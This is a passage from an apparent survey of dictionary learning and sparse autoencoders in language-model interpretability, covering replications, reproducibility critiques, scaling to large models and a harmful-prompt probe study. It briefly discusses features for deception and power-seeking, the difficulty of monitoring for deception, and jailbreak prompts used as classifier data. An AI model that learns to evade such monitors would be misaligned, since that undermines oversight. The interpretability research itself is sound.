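Four hand-picked features are weak evidence about the thousands of others in the dictionary, so Bricken and colleagues also tested the dictionary as a whole. Their averages exclude the 460 of 4,096 features that never or almost never fired. Other researchers have since tested most of these general claims on larger models, and some have held up better than others.

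### Scores over the whole range of activation

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons without being told which were which. For each one he formed an interpretation from the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted. He then scored the interpretation out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU test, the researchers divided the activation range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from each interval separately.

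Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A gap this large is unlikely to come from chance or small differences in judgement. However, Jermyn was the only judge and worked on the project, and he may often have been able to guess which units were neurons because their examples were so mixed. One neuron in this model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

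Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggested that some learned directions may lie at a slight angle to the correct ones, which would cause errors mainly at low activations.

They also ran OpenAI's explain-and-predict test, using Claude, Anthropic's language model, instead of GPT-4 and examples from the whole range of activation. Features again scored clearly higher than neurons, but this ranking depends on how the examples are weighted. When the researchers weighted them by how often such text occurs, many features' scores dropped to nearly zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Features fire so rarely that almost all the weight then falls on random text, where even a few false positives can ruin a score.

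Another test covered only a feature's effect on the model's output. Claude read a feature's explanation and judged whether the feature would promote each token in a list. Half the tokens were ones it did promote and half were random. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence because neither the autoencoder nor Claude had access to the output weights of the tested tokens.

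Neel Nanda's replication, on a one-layer model with GeLU neurons, also produced many interpretable features. He found that only 4 per cent of the feature directions corresponded closely to a single neuron, and another 4 per cent to a group of two to ten. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons, so the model's individual neurons would be a poor substitute for the dictionary features.

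### Circuits made of neurons

A later result seems to point the other way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. A circuit here is a set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task, and a basis is sparse if a small set is enough. (The lead author is not the Arora of the 2016 work on word senses.)

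The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured this preference, m, as the difference between the two tokens' scores. They then replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

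Here m_none is the preference when every unit is set to its average value. They also did the reverse, setting only the units inside the circuit to their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measurement because it is sufficient for the behaviour, and 0 on the second because it is necessary.

Earlier work had mostly compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the second weight matrix. Those are residual-stream coordinates, as weak a baseline as the ones Huben and colleagues used. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output coordinates.

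The rest of the gap came from how researchers choose the units. A standard method estimates a unit's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between two sentences by the gradient of m, averaged over several points between them. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed linear one for a given sentence and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores, roughly matching the autoencoder features.

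This doesn't contradict the 2023 scores. Jermyn asked whether a person can say what a unit responds to in any text, whereas Arora and colleagues asked how few units control one behaviour in sentences built from four templates. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text could work well in the verb circuit, because none of the test sentences are Korean. The models also differ. The 2023 model had 512 ReLU neurons, while Llama has a newer kind of MLP layer that, the researchers suggest, may store more features without becoming less sparse. Arora and colleagues also applied their autoencoders to the MLP layer's output, whereas Anthropic applied its own to neuron activations, so the newer work did not test the 2023 method directly.

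The paper also gives some evidence that neurons can be meaningful. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. The researchers traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. When they suppressed the neurons for Texas, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

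An advocate of dictionaries could reply that 23 neurons chosen from 257 are no more representative than Anthropic's four features. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But their result removes one common argument for dictionaries, that neurons can't give compact circuits, and new dictionary methods should now have to beat neurons as a baseline.

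### A transformer with shuffled weights

A dictionary learned from activations might describe the text a model reads rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, then learned a dictionary from the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys the arrangement that encodes what the model learned.

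Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". This makes sense because even a scrambled network starts with a fixed vector for each token, so a common token produces similar activations each time it appears. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation of them.

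Jermyn gave the trained model's features higher scores than the shuffled model's. The trained model's features also did better in the test with promoted tokens, where the shuffled model's scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But when Claude had to predict activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score. This was because of the single-token features, which are easy to explain because each always fires on the same token, such as "file". When these were excluded, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as low as neurons.

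In a result that appears only in the paper's appendix, a scrambled network got a higher activation score than a working one. This matters because that score was the basis for one of the three arguments that features are more interpretable than neurons.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model explain them, and tested the explanations with fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether a feature fires on marked tokens.

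The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the consistent vectors that tokens have before training.

In the 2023 paper, automated scores distinguished random from trained one-layer models on the test with promoted tokens, but not on the test with activations, where the shuffled model did better. Heap and colleagues' statement that the scores distinguished the two is therefore true only of the first test.

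They don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models, and they provide part of the defence themselves. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In random models it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. So the dictionaries differed in a way that the average score didn't reflect.

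This criticism also doesn't affect the removal experiment on the Arabic feature, because a shuffled model can't predict Arabic in the first place, so removing a feature couldn't make it worse at doing so. The criticism applies to claims about the typical feature, which rest mostly on scores.

### Finding the same features again

If dictionary learning finds features that really exist in a model, it should find them every time. Bricken and colleagues had compared the Arabic feature between transformers trained from different random seeds, and they extended this comparison to the whole dictionary. Neuron 7 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 7 in the other, so they couldn't compare the features' directions and instead matched features by how strongly their activations correlated.

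The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest match in the other model's dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features therefore recur much more reliably than neurons, but a typical feature's closest match still accounts for only about half (0.72², or 52 per cent) of the variance in its activations. The poorer matches could reflect real differences between the models, or the two dictionaries may have divided the same information differently.

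As with the Arabic feature, matched features often agreed much less on output weights than on activations. In the most extreme case, two features for an abbreviated journal name in citations had activations that correlated at 0.98 but output weights that correlated negatively, although both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next. When the researchers combined each feature's activation with its effect on the token that actually followed, the matched features again agreed well.

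Many features also resembled ones reported in other models, such as the SoLU neurons for hexadecimal numbers and capital letters, and the "prime factors" and French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who searches thousands of features for familiar ones will probably find several.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. By this measure, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for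 autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Shared features tended to have better explanations, but some unshared ones had excellent explanations. One fired on abbreviated names of countries in citations of United States court cases. A second autoencoder had no equivalent, and its closest feature fired on fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

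These percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.72. Paulo and Belrose compared directions and required a one-to-one match, while Bricken and colleagues compared activations and let several features share a match. More importantly, Paulo and Belrose's main results come from k-sparse autoencoders, which fix the number of active features. They found that autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind Anthropic used in 2023, were more consistent. Earlier tests of such autoencoders on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, had found over 90 per cent of features in both runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs on three layers gave similar results with either of two seeds. So the 2023 method may have been more reproducible than some of its successors, though Paulo and Belrose also found that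 agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

In the most detailed response to these findings, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between individual features matters less than it seems. They trained 96 k-sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

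Removing the unstable features barely changed the quality of the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable features fired less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as capital letters and parts of words.

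Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same regions of activation space, even though their directions differed. In a simple example that is not from the paper, one run could cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce every point in the plane using positive coefficients. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared.

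This is a good reply to the claim that unstable features are noise, but it doesn't show that each feature is a natural part of the model, because nothing in the example favours one set of directions over the other. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that some of the instability is avoidable. They pooled features from several runs and started a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often, and it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

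### How much of the layer the dictionary captured

To find out how much the features left unexplained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer predicted text. They compared this with the damage from setting all the MLP activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dictionary) / (L_zero − L_model)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the model's loss, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 per cent. For example, if the loss were 3.00 normally and 4.00 with the layer zeroed, recovering 79 per cent would mean a loss of 3.21 with the dictionary's reconstruction.

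The researchers gave several reasons not to conclude that they understood 79 per cent of the layer. Some features aren't interpretable, and even those that are may respond to unrelated things when weakly active. Each further percentage point also probably requires many more features than the last, because the remaining loss comes from a long tail of rare ones. The researchers kept finding rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, which suggests that even 131,072 features did not cover everything this small model represents.

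The comparison with zero also inflates the result. A layer is never all zeros in training, so the model may perform especially badly when it is, which makes any reconstruction look good. The paper's appendix calls the percentage an overestimate for this reason. It adds that a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP layer can recover a similarly high share of the loss. By this measure, a small part of a layer's capacity accounts for most of its benefit.

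Later dictionaries for GPT-2 illustrate both problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a series at one point in the residual stream and calculated the loss recovered against two baselines, zeros and average activations.

| Features in the dictionary | Loss recovered, compared with zeros | Loss recovered, compared with averages |
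|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

For the smallest dictionary, switching to averages raises the unexplained share from 8.5 to 12.4 per cent, even though the dictionary is unchanged. The unexplained share also shrinks slowly with size. In the table, a dictionary 128 times as large still leaves about 2 or 3 per cent unexplained. A dictionary that recovers over 90 per cent can still lack many features. When the researchers doubled the smallest dictionary to 1,536 features, 657 of the new dictionary's features had no close counterpart in the old one. These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's 79 per cent, because zeroing the residual stream destroys far more than zeroing one MLP layer.

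Bricken and colleagues argued that their percentage measured something real, because removing or activating individual features changed the predictions in the expected way. They would have preferred to measure how much of the model people can explain in words, by replacing activations with those a language model predicts from the written explanations, as OpenAI had done for neurons. But they estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

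### One base64 feature becomes three

Larger dictionaries also divided existing features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on all base64 text. There were three base64 features in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384.

Besides the main base64 feature and the one for single digits, the 4,096-feature dictionary had a third with no obvious rule. One clue was that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64. When the researchers decoded the passages that activated each feature most strongly, only the third feature's passages contained stretches of ordinary text. The model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, which nobody had thought to look for.

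Features for technical writing split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger one had a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and others for algebra and physics. One dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The splits didn't form a neat tree, because features sometimes merged as well as split.

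Feature splitting could explain some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Such a feature would be redundant in an MLP layer, because the rest of the model can already predict what usually follows a given token. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" features, which the small dictionary had apparently combined into one. Each fired in a different context and had different effects on the output.

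These results changed the picture of superposition. Features in the toy models had spread out as evenly as possible to reduce interference, but related features in the language model clustered in similar directions. Some related features occur together, but the researchers suspected that they clustered mainly because they have similar effects. Two features that fire on full stops in different contexts should both make a space and a capital letter more likely to follow, so it makes sense for them to activate the neurons in similar ways. In some clusters, the model might represent a continuous range of properties rather than separate features, and a dictionary could keep dividing that range indefinitely.

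*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return summaries of that set. If so, choosing the right number of features isn't very important, because a dictionary that is too small would still show the same features in less detail. This is the main defence of dictionary learning against the complaint that its features depend on the size of the dictionary.

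### When features absorb or combine others

That defence requires a larger dictionary to add detail without distorting the existing features. Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is one way such distortion can occur. As Paulo and Belrose explain, a dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with "L" and a specific feature for "lion", and the general feature may then fail to fire on "lion". The sparsity penalty encourages this, just as it favours a combined unit for mathematics and algebra, because one active feature can replace two.

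Because of absorption, a feature can fail to fire on some words that fit its apparent meaning, and its strongest examples won't show these gaps. Someone using the general feature to find words starting with "L" would miss "lion" without knowing why. The Arabic feature didn't fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature did. This looks similar, but nobody has shown that absorption was the cause. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their dictionaries for MLP layers, but cautioned that researchers had mostly used the test for it on the residual stream.

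Leask and colleagues asked more generally whether any dictionary could provide canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They first tested completeness by moving features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. The reconstruction improved when a feature added new information, and usually got worse when the smaller dictionary already had that information, because it was then counted twice.

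Both kinds were common. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. On text where this feature fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some features entirely, whereas the conjecture about splitting might suggest that it only represented the same features more coarsely.

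The researchers then tested whether features could be broken down. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". The penalty favours the larger dictionary because it activates fewer features at once, even though it contains nothing new and hides the simpler structure.

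To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E", among others. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the features of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that some features in large dictionaries are combinations of those in smaller ones.

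But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the other 45 per cent, so a feature that is "not atomic" may still contain information that its parts don't.

Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the argument about combinations when they discussed the many features for "the". They accepted that the L1 penalty might be creating some of them but thought the model probably needed others. If "the" and physics were separate features, their effects on the token scores would add up, and "the" would raise the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount in a physics paper as in a recipe. A combined feature can raise it only where both are present, which allows sharper predictions. A meta-SAE can't settle whether the model needs combined features, because it examines only the directions in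 a dictionary, not how the model uses them.

Leask and colleagues, who included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, still thought sparse autoencoders could be useful, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They did not claim to know whether canonical units exist. They experimented on two fairly small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and did not test the very large dictionaries that Anthropic had trained by then.

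## From October 2023: which groups adopted dictionary learning, and which drew back

Most of these doubts came after dictionary learning had spread. Neel Nanda published a replication alongside Anthropic's paper in October 2023, and within a year researchers had trained dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4. Careful tests of whether the features were useful came later, and in March 2025 one of the largest groups cut back its work on the method.

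### A replication on one graphics card

Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes training a dictionary of 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics card, with a quarter of the data Anthropic had used. The dictionary recovered 92 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, measured against a baseline of setting all the activations to zero. Replacing the activations with their averages recovered 25 per cent, so the dictionary recovered about 89 per cent against that stricter baseline.

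About 60 per cent of the features almost never fired, compared with 11 per cent in Anthropic's main dictionary. Nanda thought this might be because he had used a simpler way of reviving dead features. Of the first eight other features he examined, six seemed interpretable. This supports Anthropic's claim that interpretable features are common, but eight is too few to estimate how common.

Nanda was surprised that 92 per cent of the remaining features were spread over many neurons. He counted a feature as spread out if the ten neurons with the largest weights contributed less than 35 per cent of the sum of its squared decoder weights. He had expected many features to use only a few neurons, because few neurons fire on any one input. But he couldn't rule out that the true directions were sparser and the autoencoder had added noise.

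Nanda also noticed that much of the dictionary's capacity was wasted. The 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream of only 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the activation space's dimensions can't affect the rest of the model. He suggested training on the MLP layer's output instead, which would make the autoencoder a quarter of the size.

### Open dictionaries for small models

In December 2023, Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller published two sets of dictionaries, with their code, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They had wanted dictionaries for another project and had none, so they trained their own on the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. Marks called them "decent, but not amazing". In the larger dictionaries, with 32,768 features, only 12 to 23 per cent of the features were alive. The smaller ones, with 8,192 features, recovered more of the loss, but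 their features seemed less interpretable.

Marks suspected that very frequent features were improving the smaller dictionaries' statistics without meaning much. To check, he removed the most frequent quarter of one dictionary's features, 2,041 in all. The average number of features active on a token fell from 175 to just under 40, and the reconstruction became much less accurate. But the loss recovered fell only from 90 per cent to 78 per cent, which was about the larger dictionary's figure at that layer. Much of what the frequent features reconstructed apparently made little difference to the model's predictions.

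In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published 12 dictionaries of about 25,000 features each, covering the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Each took about three hours to train, whereas a week earlier a single dictionary of 50,000 features had taken him 20 hours and cost about $10. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* attributed much of the improvement to "ghost gradients", a method Anthropic had described the month before, which pushes dead features towards the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. After a reader found an error in his code, Bloom concluded that the method had not been working as intended, and that there were fewer dead features partly because he had made the dictionaries smaller. The dictionaries were still usable, but the mistake shows that people were adopting training methods before anyone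 had tested them properly.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) also extended the method to attention layers in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained a dictionary on it. Each feature's direction then has a section for each head, and the magnitude of that section indicates how much the head contributes. They examined 30 live features per layer and judged 80 per cent interpretable in GPT-2 small and 66 per cent in one layer of Google's Gemma 2B.

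They then looked at the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. This complicates the picture from 2021, when attention layers seemed to be the part of a transformer that researchers could already interpret. The dictionaries also suggested why a model has several induction heads that seem to do the same job. Kissane and colleagues confirmed with separate tests that some of these heads respond mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, and others when only a short stretch does.

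### Scaling to Claude and GPT-4

Large laboratories worked on the training method as well as the size of the dictionaries. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed the problem that the L1 penalty makes autoencoders underestimate coefficients. Their encoder has one part that decides whether a feature is present and another that estimates its strength, and the penalty applies only to the first. When the two parts share weights, each unit computes

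f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where z is the unit's input and θ is a learned threshold. Suppose interference gives a unit an input of 0.3, and the real feature gives it an input of 2. A ReLU unit needs a bias of −0.3 to ignore the interference, but this also lowers the real reading to 1.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the 2 unchanged.

In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones to reconstruct the activations equally well. To allow for the extra computation that gating requires, the researchers gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 per cent more features. In a small blinded study, people found features from the two kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

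In May 2024, Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest had 256 times as many features as the largest dictionary of October 2023, but 65 per cent of them were dead, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

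The features were much more abstract than those for Arabic script or base64. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery, deception and descriptions of AI systems seeking power. But Templeton and colleagues cautioned that having a feature for lying does not mean that a model lies.

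The researchers could no longer check a feature with a few lines of code, so they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched the description of each of four features. Text that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, but the match was poorer when the activation was weak. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. This is a serious gap for safety, because someone monitoring a deception feature would need to know how often deception occurs without the feature firing.

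OpenAI then trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. The k-sparse autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. The researchers also started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and trained the dead features to predict the remaining error. Only 7 per cent of the features were dead.

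The paper also shows that the usual comparison, with a model whose activations are set to zero, can make a dictionary look much better than it is. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, 98.2 per cent of the loss was recovered by that measure, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing budget.

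Few researchers outside these companies could train dictionaries on this scale, and neither Claude nor GPT-4 was open to them. Google DeepMind therefore published a set for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training them took more than 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Two months later, *Llama Scope* (2024) added 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

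| Date | Who | Model | What they published | Months since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nanda | One-layer GeLU model | Two dictionaries, code and a tutorial | 0 |
| December 2023 | Marks and Mueller | Pythia-70M | Two sets of dictionaries and code | 2 |
| February 2024 | Bloom | GPT-2 small | 12 dictionaries and code | 4 |
| April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Up to Gemma 7B | A new autoencoder design | 6 |
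| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Results and examples of features | 7 |
| June 2024 | Kissane and colleagues | Up to Gemma 2B | Dictionaries for attention layers and a circuit viewer | 8 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Code, GPT-2 small dictionaries and a viewer for GPT-4's features | 8 |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, up to 27B | More than 400 dictionaries | 10 |
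| October 2024 | *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 dictionaries | 12 |

These groups were less independent than they appear in the table. Nanda co-wrote three of the later papers, the two from Google DeepMind and the one on attention layers. He also co-supervised the work behind Bloom's dictionaries. Hoagy Cunningham, who scored the Pythia dictionaries in 2023, co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

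### Why dictionary learning spread so quickly

Anyone with a rented graphics card could train a dictionary for a small model, and after December 2023 many people didn't need to train their own. Marks and Mueller started from working code, copying most of Anthropic's recipe and taking from Nanda a way to avoid storing all the activations. Bloom also started from working code, and combined advice from Anthropic with advice from Arthur Conmy, who later contributed to Google DeepMind's papers.

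People could also look at the results without writing any code. Anthropic had published a page for each feature, showing the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, and Callum McDougall wrote a public version of the software. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin and Bloom announced in March 2024, let visitors browse the features of published dictionaries. This made the method easy to learn and to believe in, since striking examples are persuasive even when the feature's weaker activations have no clear pattern.

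For companies, dictionaries turned part of interpretability into a familiar engineering problem. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell predictably as they used more computation, much as it does for language models, so they could plan how many features to train and for how long. In an undated progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. But nobody had a reliable measure of whether a dictionary was good, because a falling loss showed only that the autoencoders were improving at their training task, not that they were more useful to people.

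### From dictionaries to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model computes one feature from another. An MLP layer lies between the features before it and those after it, and each feature typically involves many neurons. Researchers could measure a connection on one input, but it might be different on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a network to imitate the layer instead of reconstructing its activations. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts its output, using many hidden units of which only a few are active:

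z = ReLU(Wx + b)

MLP(x) ≈ Dz + c

Leaving aside normalisation, the contribution of feature i in one layer to the input of feature j in a later layer, along the path that doesn't pass through attention, is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the text. If the fixed product is 0.5, then feature i always adds half its activation to feature j's input, whatever the sentence. The same approach links features to words. For one GPT-2 feature, the tokens with the strongest fixed connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess from the weights alone that it fires on Polish surnames. In a blinded comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Marks and Mueller had briefly tried the same architecture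 in December 2023 and decided not to pursue it.

Anthropic developed the idea further in March 2025 with a method called circuit tracing, which used cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers replaced the MLP layers with these features, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms for what the features failed to reproduce. The remaining connections were then linear, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one graph connected Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, an example that Arora and colleagues later traced through neurons. Each graph describes a single prompt, and because the attention patterns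 are fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

By early 2025, researchers had shown many interpretable features but few tasks that dictionaries did better than other methods. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if dictionaries would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that wasn't before. They expected dictionaries to have an advantage at recognising harmful requests, even ones in an unfamiliar form, so they chose that task.

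The researchers trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful in ways not found in the training data.

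They compared linear probes, which can use the whole activation vector, with probes that could use only a few dictionary features. They expected the dictionary probes to do better on the new examples. A linear probe might pick up accidental differences between the two training datasets, while a few meaningful features should capture harmful intent itself.

The linear probe generalized better than the dictionary probes. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new examples. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data. Dictionary probes with about 20 features scored almost perfectly on examples similar to those in training, but noticeably worse on the new ones.

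The team wondered whether the dictionaries performed worse because their training data included no conversations in which the model replied. Training them further on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap. Another experiment suggested that the dictionaries had lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar examples and by 0.048 on new ones.

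It isn't clear what went wrong. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would give a poor sparse probe. Or the dictionary might lack the right features, or represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues thought several of these were probably true. The dictionaries could also hardly have beaten the baseline of 0.999 on this task. The researchers would still have counted it as a success if the dictionaries had come close while finding something different, but the dictionaries didn't do that on the new examples.

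Dictionaries did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a useful feature seemed to fire on question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probes more reliable too.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for the time being, because of this result and negative results from other groups. They said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and doubted that related methods such as transcoders would transform interpretability soon, if ever. They also said dictionaries would remain one of their tools.

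### Strong baselines, and the replies

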